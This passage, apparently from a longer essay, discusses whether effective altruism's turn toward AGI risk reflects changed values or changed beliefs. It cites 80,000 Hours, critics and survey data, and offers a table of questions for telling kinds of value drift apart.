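The argument about the movement's values returned in March 2025. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, announced that it would put its new effort into helping with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant and that fairly little work had gone into reducing them. These reasons are all claims about the world, so by its own account 80,000 Hours had changed its means rather than its values.

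One critic accepted that much of this made sense but feared that people who were building connections and softening their message to have influence when it mattered would lose sight of their original goal. The critic compared them to people who decide that a certain house or job will make them happy, then become so absorbed in getting it that they forget why they wanted it. As a safeguard, the critic suggested that they look directly at the suffering on factory farms from time to time and explain why their AI project matters more. Someone who couldn't do this might have turned a means into an end, or might just be bad at explaining their reasons.

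Arden Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, agreed that some signs were worrying, but had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the usual approach was best for the world. Koehler thought it would be hard to stay open to new ideas about how to do good while pursuing the chosen means with enough focus to succeed. Nadia had the same difficulty once she had settled on medicine.

Will Aldred described three ways seeking influence could go wrong. People might keep gathering influence and never get round to using it. Their values, or their organisation's, might shift a little with each compromise until they no longer cared about the original aim. Or they might have been seeking status all along. Among effective altruists, people gain status by reducing existential risks, but in the wider world they gain it by doing things that look impressive. Aldred guessed that this third problem was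 the most common.

If Aldred's guess is right, many cases of apparent value drift involve no change in basic values. A person who always most wanted the respect of those around them would work on existential risks in one crowd and switch to something else after joining another. Old friends would be wrong to say that this person had stopped caring about the future, because it was never what the person most cared about.

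Members also disagree about what the movement's end is. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* criticises the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement. It starts from a common description of effective altruism as a question rather than an ideology, and objects that the movement now steers people along established paths. If AI is the right answer, settling on it would be a success for a movement whose end is to do the most good, but a betrayal for one whose end is to keep asking how. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, proposes a middle position in which the movement takes on the transition to a world with AGI but works on neglected questions beyond traditional AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems.

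Surveys can't settle whether members have changed their minds, because different people answer each year. Rethink Priorities (2025), in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose average rating has risen steadily since the surveys first included them. But if supporters of global health leave and newcomers arrive because of AI, the averages will change even if nobody's values or beliefs do.

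### Questions for telling the explanations apart

The table below lists six explanations for a change in what someone does, with a question that would help to identify each.

| Explanation | Question | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| New belief | What if the old belief turned out to be true after all? | They go back to the old goal |
| New circumstances | What if the old options were open again? | They take them, and until then look for other ways to the same end |
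| New specification | Would they have accepted the new aim earlier as part of what they meant? | They defend it by appealing to cases they already cared about |
| Habit | What if their routine changed and they knew the purpose had gone? | They stop, and make no effort to start again |
| Means that became an end | What if something else served the original purpose better? | They refuse the substitute and go out of their way to continue |
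| Changed basic value | What if they faced the old choice again, with the same facts, options and idea of the end? | They choose differently, and other goals that depended on the old value change too |

Suppose a member turned to longtermism, the first change on Marisa's list, and went from paying for mosquito nets in 2015 to funding work on existential risks by 2022. A member who switched because of a new belief would go back to nets, as April would, if a convincing report showed that the work on existential risks had almost no chance of success. One who switched because other donors were already paying for all the nets would go back when those donors pulled out. If the donations were only a habit, they would end when the member's bank card expired. And if work on existential risks had become an end in itself, the member would want to stay involved even after hearing that others could do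 it better.

We could test for a changed value by offering the member the choice they faced in 2015, with the odds as they saw them then. Autumn would now turn down the nets, but so would someone who had always believed that everyone matters and had since decided that "everyone" includes future people. To tell these two apart, we would need to know whether the member would have accepted in 2015 that they meant to include future people in "everyone". An old email might show this. If the member had never thought about future people, there may be no answer to find, and we couldn't use the table to classify the case.

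It also doesn't settle whether the values of the movement as a whole changed. Some members changed their minds as April did, others as Autumn did, and some joined later and never preferred nets. We would first have to decide whether the movement's values are the principles it states, the average of what its members want, or what its money pays for. By 2022 the principles had hardly changed but the spending had changed a great deal, which is roughly what Marisa and the commenter ended up agreeing on.
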